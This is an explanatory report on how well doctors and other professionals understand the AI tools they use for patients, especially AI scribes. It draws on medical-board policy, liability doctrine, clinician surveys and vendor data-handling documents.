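# How well professionals understand the AI tools they use for patients and clients

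## Why AI oversight relies on professionals, and what they would need to understand

Doctors, lawyers, social workers and therapists use artificial intelligence (AI) products in their work for patients and clients. Some products draft meeting records, while others search case law, flag drug interactions or suggest diagnoses. Patients and clients rarely choose these products and usually cannot inspect them. Law and professional ethics mostly deal with this through professional oversight, in which a professional's review of the AI output is the main safeguard for the patient or client. "Professional" here covers anyone who owes a patient or client a duty of care or loyalty.

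Relying on professionals to oversee AI can work only if they know enough about the product to catch its mistakes and answer questions about it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

### From the vendor to the patient

A vendor makes or sells an AI tool, and a deploying organisation, such as a hospital, law firm or council, puts it into use. A professional then works with the tool, and the result affects a patient or client.

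*How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses an invented consultation that has all four. The hospital, University Health, uses an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the written record for the doctor to check. A patient, XY, wants to ask Dr M about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms but does not want audio of that to exist, so XY refuses consent to the recording. The medical assistant tells XY that most patients consent. Dr M explains that the scribe now does the documentation and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and never mentions the drugs.

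Suppose XY had asked Dr M who would hear the recording. The answer would depend partly on the version of the product. Early versions typically sent the recording to an outside company for human review, and newer versions skip that step. The answer would also depend on University Health, which might keep the audio or destroy it, and might share de-identified data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover de-identified data. Dr M cannot learn any of this from the draft note. Many doctors are in the same position, since one large American health organisation announced an AI scribe for 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

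### Why the rules hold the professional responsible

AI oversight relies on professionals partly because regulators have authority over them. State medical boards in the United States, for example, license and discipline doctors but have no such power over software companies. In its AI policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) therefore holds the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The FSMB also says that a board's scrutiny should rise as the tool's function comes closer to the practice of medicine.

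The FSMB says doctors should know a tool's design, training data and outputs well enough to judge its reliability and spot bias. They need a rationale for following a recommendation and should document why they depart from one. When an algorithm is too complex for a human to trace, the doctor need not explain each step but should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool arrived at its output. It is hard to see what that interpretation could be. The tool may supply its own explanation, but the physician Ashoo (2026) points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the model generates that explanation too, and that nobody should assume it records how the model reached its conclusion.

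The FSMB says doctors who use AI scribes must still review the record and will likely be held responsible for harm caused by an inaccurate one. It also says they should know what security measures protect the data and be ready to tell patients how the tool uses and shares it.

The FSMB also said that hospitals and insurers that select decision-support tools should educate doctors about them, provide performance reports and review the tools regularly, and that developers should build tools that boards can audit. But a board that can discipline a doctor who falls short has no comparable power over a vendor that never produces a performance report. The FSMB has since set up a group to reassess the policy, as it announced in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). The group will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision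 by a doctor, where a policy that relies on the doctor's review is least useful.

The professional also has training that the patient lacks, and a rule in US product law, the learned intermediary doctrine, is based on that difference. Normally a manufacturer must warn the people who use its product about the dangers. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, it may warn the doctor instead, as Groban (2024) explained for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. The doctor can weigh the risks for a particular patient, and courts reason that the patient has no way to evaluate highly technical information. Once the doctor has been adequately warned, the doctor takes on the duty to inform the patient. If the doctor fails to do so, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not against the manufacturer.

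An adequate warning must cover any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical community does not already know about. If the manufacturer fails to give one, the patient can sue it, and Groban stressed that the doctrine creates no immunity. Michelle Himes, the plaintiff, had received electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. She alleged that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned her doctor of the risk of permanent brain damage and amnesia. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. The court held that she could still prove causation by showing that he would have passed a stronger warning on to her and that a prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment, even against his advice. Groban noted in a footnote that Somatics's lawyer asserted the doctor had never read any of the material the company sent him. The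 court did not decide whether that was true, but if it was, a stronger warning in that material would not have reached him or Himes.

It is unsettled how far the doctrine extends to AI. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish chatbots that advise patients directly from AI that advises a clinician, such as a program in the patient record that suggests a dose. A chatbot has no intermediary, so the reason for shielding its developer no longer applies. The developer may still be shielded when a clinician is involved, although Etkin and Joralemon note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can meaningfully mediate for a system whose reasoning is opaque to her.

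*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) gives a more specific reason for this doubt. The doctrine presumes that the doctor is well placed to evaluate the product's risks. However, when a language model (AI that generates text) produces a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the fabrication. It is also unclear what an adequate warning would contain. In *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects developers to struggle to disclose known failures and uncertainty without overstating the risks. Gerke and Simon think a tool that only transcribes is unlikely to count as a medical device under federal law, so AI scribes may fall outside the doctrine's usual scope.

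So professionals may be held responsible without getting the warning they were supposed to receive. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, worry that clinicians will be held legally liable for errors over which they have limited control. Gerke and Simon see less incentive for doctors to study their tools than this liability might suggest, because US informed consent law probably does not require doctors to tell patients about an AI scribe's risks, and doctors who don't have to explain the risks have less reason to learn them. Bar associations tell lawyers to understand the tools they use.

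### Four meanings of "understanding"

A rule that professionals must understand a tool could be asking for any of the following, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Knowing that the tool uses AI. Dr M knows that a program composed the draft note and did not just type up dictation. A survey question can establish this, if the researcher can check the answer against what the hospital has actually installed.
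2. Knowing its data flow, which is the path that information takes through the product: what it captures, where it sends and stores the information, who can read it, how long the vendor keeps it and whether the vendor trains models on it. This calls for test questions with an answer key. The key has to come from the contract and settings in force at that hospital, because a brochure may describe another version.
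3. Knowing its failure modes, the characteristic ways in which it goes wrong, and how often each occurs. Somebody first has to measure the error rates in conditions like Dr M's. Only then can a researcher test whether Dr M knows them.
4. Noticing an error in the case at hand. To study this, researchers give reviewers outputs that contain errors the researchers already know about, and work out the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewers notice and correct.

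The failure that comes up most often is hallucination, where an AI system states something as fact although nothing in its sources supports it. For example, XY's note might include a line that the patient denies using drugs, when nobody had raised the subject. Such a line reads just like the true ones around it. Scribes can also leave things out or transcribe them wrongly. Gerke and Simon mention that a tool may transcribe patients with strong accents badly if its training included too few voices like theirs.

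Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output that they would have found to be wrong if they had checked it. Because of this bias, a professional who knows how a tool fails can still miss an error. A doctor might explain hallucinations to a student in the morning and sign a note containing one that evening. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026), a paper on AI scribes, lists automation bias among the obstacles to catching errors, along with complacency and a lack of time and training. More training may not be enough. In a randomised trial that Ashoo describes, physicians with 20 hours of training still showed automation bias.

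This is why the usual research methods cannot replace one another. A self-rating measures confidence, and a doctor who has never heard that hospitals can share de-identified data has no reason to rate herself lower for not knowing it. A knowledge test can be marked against correct answers, but its questions can prompt the right answer. If a researcher asks Dr M whether a scribe can invent findings, Dr M will probably say yes, but nothing in a draft note raises the possibility. A detection experiment comes closest to measuring protection, although people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they would in a clinic. A good score also reveals little about what else they understand, since a doctor who remembers the consultation well could correct most of the note without knowing where the audio went.

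A detection rate doesn't mean much by itself either, because the number of errors left in the record also depends on how many the tool makes. In a hypothetical case, if a scribe makes 20 errors in 100 notes and doctors catch 60% of them, 8 remain. If an update raises the tool's errors to 50 and doctors still catch 60%, 20 remain. The detection rate also depends partly on what happens to the data. A hospital that destroys recordings quickly protects its patients' privacy, but, as Gerke and Simon observe, it may leave the doctor with only memory to check the transcript against.

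### The comparison with prescription drugs

All this may seem to demand too much, because doctors safely prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Physicians used aspirin for nearly a century before anyone could explain its effects, and researchers still cannot say why lithium steadies mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, concedes that this is the best objection to its case. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. The sceptical publications cite paracetamol, metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples. On their view, good test results justify a treatment, and a theory of why it works is a bonus. Theories can even do harm. Surgeons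 long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory of how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed it was false.

The objection seems right about mechanism. A doctor who cannot explain how a neural network works is no worse off than one who cannot explain how lithium works. But the doctor who prescribes lithium knows a great deal about it, including the dose, the side effects, the patients who should avoid it and the blood tests to order. She knows these things because other people studied the drug. The manufacturer had to run trials before a regulator would license it. The label lists the known harms, or failure modes in the terms used above, often with their frequencies. After launch, regulators collect reports of new harms and can change the label or withdraw the drug.

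AI tools often have much less evidence behind them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that AI does not need a randomised trial before clinics use it. Its example is software that selects embryos for in vitro fertilisation from time-lapse video, which came into use without any trial against human embryologists. It adds that a proper trial would test the AI together with the people who use it, because the outcome depends on both. Some products do need a regulator's authorisation. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), evaluation of these products still centres on the time of authorisation, though their performance can change once hospitals use them with different patients and in different workflows.

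Drug test results also apply more reliably in new settings than test results for AI models do. One of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, however, the lighting was poor and many of the images were ungradable, a problem that a tablet would not have. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such cases show a need for open development and good training data, and that an explanation of each output would not have helped. That is a fair answer. A doctor could compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial, but only if the vendor discloses who was in the training data.

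The scribe in XY's consultation is subject to few checks. If it only transcribes, it probably needs no authorisation as a medical device. HIPAA governs the use and disclosure of XY's information, not the accuracy of the note. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* reports that there are no established standards for an audit trail of how a scribe generated a note. University Health may have tested the scribe itself. If it did not, it has only the vendor's claims, and accepting those without evidence means relying on self-attestation. The remaining check is Dr M's reading of the draft. The Digital Medicine Society cautions that having a "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee oversight, which requires time, information and the authority to overrule the tool. Dr M may have the authority, but the time has to come out of the next patient's appointment,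 and the vendor holds most of the information.

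## What clinicians say they know about AI

Most of the evidence on whether clinicians understand AI comes from surveys in which they describe their own use, training and knowledge. These surveys show how many clinicians believe they use AI and whether they have had training. They show much less about whether clinicians understand how data moves through AI tools or how those tools fail, because researchers have rarely tested clinicians' knowledge of AI with factual questions.

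### Using AI and knowing about it

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* has the most detailed figures on use. The association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, ran the survey itself from January 15 to February 2, 2026, and 1,692 physicians took part. The survey listed 17 uses of AI and asked which of them "you currently incorporate into your practice". Doctors could also answer that they used none, or that they were unsure what their practice offered. Of the 1,342 who answered this question, 72% picked at least one use, 19% picked none and 9% were unsure.

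The AMA adds the first two groups together and reports that 81% of physicians have "any awareness or use of AI". Its executive summary then says that over 80% currently use AI at work, although its own chart shows reported use at 72%. Doctors who are unsure what their practice offers may well be using AI, but they have not reported doing so.

The AMA's earlier surveys make it possible to follow the answers over time:

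| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Reported use has nearly doubled since 2023, but some of the increase may come from doctors noticing AI that they already had. A doctor who had used AI-written chart summaries since 2024, but learned only in 2025 that AI wrote them, would appear in these figures as a new user. The AMA acknowledges this, and it did not check doctors' answers against what their practices had installed. It also added two uses to the list for 2026.

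The 9% who were unsure are only the doctors who realise they don't know. A doctor who hasn't noticed that her record system uses AI will answer "none". In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2026) asked 445 doctors with intensive care experience whether they had "knowingly" used AI at work, and 22.9% said yes. A doctor who had used AI without knowing it could truthfully say no. In a 2024 survey of 182 health care practitioners in the United Arab Emirates, a substantial proportion were uncertain about recognising AI in software (*Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*).

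Many doctors have also been unsure whether they may use AI at all. For *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues surveyed 941 physicians at US academic institutions, more than half of them still in specialist training. Of these physicians, 51.6% did not know whether their health system allowed AI in clinical practice, and another third said it did not. Only 146 said it did, and 77 of those were using it. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues think some of the uncertainty arose because doctors have no shared idea of what "artificial intelligence" covers, as people use the term for anything from virtual assistants to surgical navigation.

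That survey closed in November 2023, when far fewer doctors used AI, and was published two years later. It may not represent academic physicians even for 2023. The researchers emailed the coordinators of 4,405 training programmes and asked them to pass the survey on. Of these, 645 confirmed that they had, but it is unknown how many doctors saw the survey and didn't respond.

### What clinicians know about their employer's rules

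Knowing an employer's AI policy is easier for a clinician than understanding the tool, and the policy could tell her much of what she needs to know, such as which products the hospital has approved and how to check their output. The research firm Ipsos asked about such policies in a survey for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells clinical software. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, Ipsos polled 203 physicians and 152 nurses from March 11 to 14, 2026. Of those polled, 48% used generative AI, which produces text or images, every day at work.

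In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 27% of clinicians said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI, 44% said it did not, and 29% did not know. Nurses (36%) were more likely than doctors (21%) to know of a policy. Overall awareness was up from 21% in 2025.

Some of the clinicians who answered no may work at hospitals that have no policy, in which case they were right. Somebody would have to ask the hospitals to find out how many were right. Only the 29% who did not know certainly lacked the information. Wolters Kluwer, however, presents the 27% as the clinicians who knew how their workplace dealt with AI governance, which implies that the rest did not.

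The clinicians who knew of a policy often knew only parts of it. Among them, 63% understood how privacy rules such as HIPAA apply to AI and 51% knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools. Only 35% knew of guidelines for checking that output is accurate, and 22% knew of a policy that divides responsibility between the clinician and the tool. These percentages come from fewer than 100 people, so each could be off by about ten points by chance. Of all the clinicians surveyed, roughly one in ten knew of both a policy and guidelines for checking accuracy.

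In the same survey, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, largely by looking it up in databases or following the citations. Wolters Kluwer names UpToDate as an example of a trusted database without mentioning that UpToDate is its own product. The company has an obvious interest in reporting that clinicians want trusted sources, and a less obvious one in how many of them have heard of a policy. Looking things up works well for checking summaries of medical literature, which were the most common use among these clinicians. It would not help a doctor check an AI scribe's draft that records her patient as denying drug use, because no database contains the consultation.

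The gap between use and knowledge of the rules also appears outside the United States. *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* reports that 70.5% of 146 physicians at Sultan Qaboos University Hospital in Oman had used language models by late 2024, while 15.1% were aware of ethical guidelines.

### Training

In the AMA survey, 92% of physicians said they want more education and training on AI. The AMA also asked them to rate how much training they had received from each of several sources, including medical school, professional societies, employers and AI companies. Of all the physicians, 27% had received none from any source. Of those who had received some, only 11% described any of it as "a lot".

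British doctors seem to have had far less training. Kharko, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK*, surveyed 1,005 general practitioners (GPs) in January 2025 through an online network for doctors. Only 5% had received professional training on generative AI, and 11% said their employer had encouraged them to use it. The two surveys are not directly comparable, since the AMA counted training of any kind and asked a year later. Neither survey shows what the training contained, so a morning sales presentation and a course on error rates could both count.

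Wanting training is also weak evidence of ignorance, because an expert may want more of it knowing how much there is to learn. In the British survey, 79% agreed that GPs will need more support or training in understanding generative AI. Among those with an opinion, 91% of untrained GPs and 84% of trained GPs agreed. Still, in Giebel and colleagues' German survey, 52.6% of doctors had difficulty finding reliable information about AI in health care, although 92% of respondents held senior posts. Only 8.3% of the doctors contacted had replied, so the difficulty could be more or less common among German doctors generally.

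The AMA also asked doctors how they would like to receive training, and AI companies were the least popular source, at 14%. Doctors have good reason to be wary of vendors who train their own customers, but an independent trainer would still need the vendor's figures to say how often a particular AI scribe hallucinates.

Few doctors seem to expect to do all the checking of AI tools themselves. In the AMA survey, 88% rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and 86% wanted their practice or hospital and the vendor of its record system to assure data privacy. Although 85% wanted a part in decisions about adopting AI, only 30% wanted to be responsible for them, and the other 55% preferred to be consulted.

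### A survey of 25 oncologists

In January and February 2026, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues invited all 42 practising oncologists and oncology trainees in Luxembourg to answer a survey, and 25 replied (*Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, 2026). All 25 had used language models, and 5 said they used them for clinical decision support. Twenty-two had no formal training in AI.

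Of the 25 oncologists who replied, 22 (88%) said they had no formal AI training. The 95% confidence interval is 70% to 96%, but it treats the 25 as a random sample from a large population. Luxembourg had only 42 oncologists, so the limits can be calculated directly. The share without training was between 52% (22 of 42), if all 17 who did not reply had been trained, and 93% (39 of 42), if none of them had. Most of Luxembourg's oncologists therefore had no formal AI training in early 2026, provided that nobody answered the anonymous form twice.

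The same calculation is much less helpful for clinical decision support, for which between 5 and 22 of the 42 (12% to 52%) could have been using language models. The category is also vague, because Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues let respondents decide what counted as decision support. They report that this use was mostly documentation, which another doctor might have put under "non-clinical tasks".

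Comparisons within such a small group are even weaker evidence. All 5 who used AI for decision support were confident in it as a supportive tool, compared with 16 of the other 20. Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues rightly treat this difference only as a hypothesis. Even a complete survey of Luxembourg's oncologists cannot establish how well oncologists in Germany are trained.

### Why most studies measure opinion

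The main weakness of these surveys is that they do not test what clinicians know, and a larger sample would not fix that. Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,005 GPs but state that they did not assess the GPs' knowledge of generative AI tools, so they cannot tell how far unfamiliarity shaped the answers. About a third of the GPs chose "don't know" when asked how generative AI would affect the risk of errors, which could reflect ignorance or a sensible reluctance to guess.

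Researchers have mostly wanted to find out whether doctors will accept AI, and opinions are the right data for that. Opinions are also far easier to collect, because researchers can ask every doctor in a country the same question about attitudes, whereas a question about data flow needs a separate answer key for each hospital.

Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, reviewed 115 surveys of doctors and medical trainees, found in a search that ran to December 2024. Seventy-six of the surveys included questions meant to measure knowledge of AI. In 66 of those, participants rated their own knowledge, and in only 10 did researchers mark answers as right or wrong.

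The review estimates that 19.6% of doctors and trainees have high knowledge of AI and 36.3% have low knowledge. These estimates are uncertain because they combine self-ratings with test results, and the results varied so widely between surveys that chance explains almost none of the variation. All 115 surveys also used convenience samples, recruited through professional societies or institutional mailing lists, so doctors with strong views on AI or more knowledge of it may have been more likely to reply.

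Self-ratings are hard to interpret even when the sample is good. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Cofini, Muselli and colleagues (2026) asked 587 Italian physicians to rate their own knowledge of AI. About 22% said they had none, 65% said basic, 11% intermediate and 2% advanced. "Basic" could mean having read a newspaper article or having taken a course. *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals* reports a survey in which 44% of medical students agreed that they understand how AI works at a basic level, compared with 34% of consultants and specialists. The students may have known more, or the senior doctors may have had a stricter idea of what counts as understanding.

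Doctors' ratings of themselves also depend on which ability they have in mind. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* describes a survey of 47 Swedish breast radiologists. About a quarter rated their AI literacy as high or somewhat high, yet 66% thought they would be competent to judge whether an AI system's assessment was correct. These answers are compatible, since a radiologist can look at the image and decide whether she agrees. Similarly, 73% of clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without an outside source, but only a detection experiment could show whether they are right.

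### Tests of knowledge

Some published knowledge scores include items that do not test knowledge. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices toward artificial intelligence among health sciences students*, a study from Palestine, reports that students answered 42.9% of seven items correctly. Two of the items were whether the student had attended an AI course or workshop and whether AI had been taught during the degree, so a student whose university offered no teaching on AI lost a point.

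The questionnaire behind the Italian survey has a similar weakness. *The I-KAPCAM-AI-Q* (Cofini, Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of the questions as assessing factual knowledge, but the question it reports is "Which of the following AI applications do you know?" A doctor can tick "chatbots" without knowing how chatbots fail. The questionnaire also has doctors rate three diagnoses from ChatGPT for a man with fever, swollen lymph nodes and a genital ulcer. In the national survey, 89% agreed with the correct one, syphilis. This exercise tests medical knowledge, and it is deliberately simple. The wrong answers were ChatGPT's diagnoses for other cases, including irritable bowel syndrome, whereas real errors by AI tools are often much more plausible.

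*Solicitude toward artificial intelligence among health care providers* describes a proper test for health care providers in Saudi Arabia, with 20 multiple-choice questions and one point for each correct answer. The questions are general, covering AI's benefits, components and roles, the barriers to it, and its principles and applications. The 10 tests that Hwang and colleagues found were also general, with statements about how AI is defined and used.

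Studies that test clinicians' knowledge of AI and compare the scores with their self-ratings are very hard to find. Hwang and colleagues list each of their 76 studies under either testing or self-rating, and none under both. So it is largely unknown how accurately clinicians rate their own knowledge of AI.

Research on other groups suggests that clinicians' self-ratings would be a poor match for their tested knowledge. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a test for the general population, notes that tested and self-rated AI literacy often correlate weakly or not at all. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competence with generative AI, also found limited agreement between the two. It describes self-ratings as useful for, say, finding out how confident people feel or what training they want, but warns against using them to decide who is proficient.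 If doctors are like other people in this respect, the 2% of Italian physicians who called their knowledge advanced may not be the best informed.

There is some evidence that clinicians overestimate what they know about AI. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review that is not about AI, cites studies in medicine in which poor performers overestimated their performance. The usual explanation is that judging one's own answer takes much the same knowledge as getting it right. In interviews with Polish health care staff, researchers noticed that many who said they knew a lot about AI understood it only at the level of popular science. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* calls this a marginal observation, since it came up in 6 of 13 sources. One hospital manager said, "The less we know, the less critically we approach it," and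 the interviews also suggested that real knowledge made people more aware of error rates and liability.

Better tests of general knowledge would still leave out much of what patients need their doctors to know. A doctor could answer all 20 Saudi questions correctly without knowing whether the vendor of her AI scribe keeps the recordings.

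## General practitioners and where AI scribes send patient data

GPs can usually look up whether a vendor keeps the recordings. The companies behind Heidi and Accurx Scribe, the two AI scribes that British GPs use most, publish documents on where the data goes. But the details vary with a practice's version and plan, and the vendors revise them. Surveys in New Zealand and the United Kingdom suggest that many GPs start using a scribe without reading such documents or asking their patients.

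### From the microphone to deletion

Accurx sells software to GP practices, and several other companies help run its scribe. Davies's *Privacy and Security* lists Accurx's sub-processors, the outside companies that may handle patient data on its behalf. Tandem Health supplies the scribe and uses ElevenLabs to transcribe the audio. According to Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors*, Microsoft's Azure cloud provides the hosting and the AI models. Accurx describes the rest of the data flow on a governance page for practices. The table uses these documents to trace the data from one consultation.

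| Step | What happens | What the GP can see |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The GP clicks a button and the scribe captures what everyone in the room says. Accurx adds the patient's NHS number and details from the record. | That the scribe is running |
| Transfer | The audio goes to Tandem and ElevenLabs. | The companies' names, if she looks up the list |
| Transcription | ElevenLabs turns the speech into text. Neither company keeps the audio after that. | The transcript, but no recording to check it against |
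| Language model | A model turns the transcript into a note. | The result, but not why the model left something out |
| Draft note | The GP corrects the draft and saves it to the patient's record. | The whole draft |
| Storage | Accurx keeps the transcript and note for 30 days, in the EU and in identifiable form. An engineer or a Tandem clinician may open them to investigate a fault. | Her own transcripts and notes |
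| Review | Clinicians check a small sample of outputs, plus any that users have reported. | The sampling policy, but probably not which patients are in the sample |
| Deletion | After 30 days Accurx deletes most outputs and keeps a few for testing. | That her copies have gone |
| Training | Accurx says it never trains the model on consultations. | A promise that she cannot check |

Accurx Scribe deletes the audio before the GP reads the draft note. She can compare the draft with the transcript, but if the software transcribes "did not" as "did", both will contain the same error. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* includes model wording for patients in which the clinician promises to delete the recording once she has checked the notes. A GP who reads this out before using Accurx Scribe is telling the patient something untrue, because the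 recording is deleted before she checks the notes.

Accurx keeps a few outputs for longer so that it can test changes to the model's standing instructions. It removes some personal data from them but protects them as if they still identified the patient. On a shorter checklist for practices, Accurx says, "Patient data is deleted after 30 days," which is true of most of the data. A GP who had read only the checklist would have no reason to doubt that all of it is deleted, and would tell a patient so.

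Even a GP who has read the full documents may be out of date. In an overview from early 2025, Tandem (2025) named Microsoft Azure as its only sub-processor for sensitive data. ElevenLabs, an American company, now receives the audio as well, although Tandem says the data stays in Europe. Accurx promises at least 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a sub-processor, so somebody at the practice should hear about it, though it may not be the GP whom the patient asks.

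Heidi's *Privacy Policy* (29 September 2026) describes a similar path with more settings. Heidi deletes the audio after processing it, unless the user turns on a feature that saves recordings. An organisation can have transcripts and notes deleted automatically after 1 to 90 days; otherwise, they stay until somebody deletes them. If a doctor copies part of a session into a chat with Heidi's assistant, the copy can outlast the session. A GP would have to know how her practice has set up the product before she could tell a patient how long the transcript will exist.

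A GP using Heidi would also have to know whether anyone pays for her account. Heidi does not train AI models on content from organisations or paid individual plans. For paid individual plans, it also rules out training on de-identified information, which is what remains once it has removed anything that identifies the patient. For organisations, the contract determines what Heidi may do with de-identified information, and for free accounts, its terms may allow training on it. Heidi also says it never trains on health information, which is consistent with those terms only because it treats de-identified information as a separate category. In its New Zealand FAQs, Heidi answers a question about whether it will sell patients' data or use it for training with "No, absolutely not!" Few patients would realise that this does not rule out training on a de-identified version of their consultation.

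That answer may have been accurate when Heidi wrote it. Heidi's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the UK version that the September text replaced, ruled out all training on patient data. It also included a promise to process UK customers' data only in the UK or the European Economic Area, except in a separate research tool. The new policy does not contain this promise, although a practice's own contract with Heidi may.

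Heidi's terms of use (2026) require doctors to have every consent needed to share their patients' information and to review the output for accuracy before relying on it. Heidi supplies the product "as is" and, as far as the law allows, limits its liability over any twelve months to the fees for that period, which are zero on the free plan.

### What New Zealand doctors told their patients

For *Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations* (2025), Ballantyne, Style and colleagues surveyed GPs and other primary care staff from 13 February to 24 March 2024. They recruited through the newsletter of the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners, social media and email. Of the 197 respondents, 164 were GPs. Seventy respondents had tried a scribe, and nearly all of those had used Nabla. No regulator in New Zealand approved or tested scribes, so each practice or clinician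 decided for itself.

Respondents could skip questions, and only about 60 users answered the ones about terms and consent. Forty-one of them (66%) had read the terms and conditions before using the tool, and 35 (59%) said they got consent from patients. Both figures could be too high for New Zealand as a whole, since people with a strong interest in AI were more likely to take part. Some who read the terms may also not have understood them.

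Of the 151 respondents who named concerns, 98 chose the security of patient data and 91 chose the risk of data leaving New Zealand. Only 58 answered the matching question about advantages, and Ballantyne and colleagues think many of the worried respondents had avoided scribes because of their concerns. If so, some of the doctors who had thought most about where patient data goes weren't using a scribe, so they had none to explain to patients.

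Most of the GPs who asked for consent described the tool in a sentence or two at the start of the consultation. Some told patients that the data was "not saved" or that "no information is stored". Others called it "encrypted" or "confidential", or said they submitted only non-identifying data. One described it as "probably similar risk to using Gmail".

The survey had no answer key for these statements, and Accurx and Heidi documents from 2026 cannot establish what Nabla did in 2024. But comparing the statements with those two data paths shows how much a patient could miss. "Not saved" would be true of the audio but not of the transcript, which Accurx keeps for 30 days. "Encrypted" means that a thief would have trouble reading the data, but the vendor's engineers may still have access. A recording of a consultation is hard to make non-identifying, though one respondent tried by not saying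 names or dates of birth aloud and pausing the recording when they were needed. From the comparison with Gmail, a patient would learn that a technology company will handle the data, but not for how long or for what purpose.

Written notices disagree as well. Kafico's *Heidi Scribe Patient Information Guide* (2025), written for patients of a British GP practice, says the audio is deleted seven days after transcription. The *Heidi Health (AI software) Privacy Notice* from another practice, High Street Practice, says "no recordings are ever stored". The first practice used Heidi only for dictation after the patient had left, so each notice may have been correct for its own set-up, but patients at either practice have no way to tell whether it was.

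Fifty of the 70 New Zealand users found the scribe helpful or very helpful, and 33 estimated that using it for every consultation could save them between half an hour and two hours a day. Others said that correcting the notes took up the time they had saved. One had stopped using the tool because its hallucinations were frequent and "often quite subtle". Another stopped trusting it after it left out critical negative findings, which are symptoms or signs a doctor has looked for and not found.

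Ballantyne and colleagues advise GPs to be cautious about vendors' marketing claims. They also note that by July 2025 an expert group at Health New Zealand, the public health service, had endorsed two scribes, including Heidi, but only in its enterprise version. A GP who heard that Heidi had official backing and signed up for a free account would be using a version the group had not endorsed. Under Heidi's current policy, that account could also have different training rules.

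### How British GPs choose a scribe

British GPs had many more products to choose from by autumn 2025. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 598 GPs conducted between 11 September and 7 October that year. In the survey, 240 GPs (40%) were using a scribe and another 136 (23%) had used one and stopped. Respondents named 34 different scribes. Heidi was the most common among current users (53%), followed by Accurx Scribe (32%).

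Asked why they had chosen their scribe, 63% of current users gave a colleague's recommendation. Only 26% had a product that their practice had commissioned, and 13% had one commissioned by a regional health body. Advertisements on social media had influenced 13% and approaches from vendors 10%. (GPs could give several reasons.)

A colleague can say whether the notes are good and whether the software crashes. She is less likely to know which companies receive the audio, and her account may have different settings. Commissioning should involve more scrutiny, because before using a scribe, a practice in England must assess its clinical safety and complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it handles. But the vendor may write much of this. Accurx offers practices an assessment with the key parts already filled in, and a busy practice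 might add little.

Of the 216 GPs who currently used a scribe and described what they did with it, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses or cross-checking a management plan. Derksen and colleagues regard this as beyond the tools' intended use. A GP who has learned to spot mistakes in a summary of what the patient said may be worse at noticing a diagnosis the tool failed to suggest.

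On 9 June 2025, three months before this survey, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, tried to stop the use of unsuitable products. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, sent a "priority notification" on AI scribes. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes him as saying that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that many vendors approaching the NHS had not met basic governance standards.

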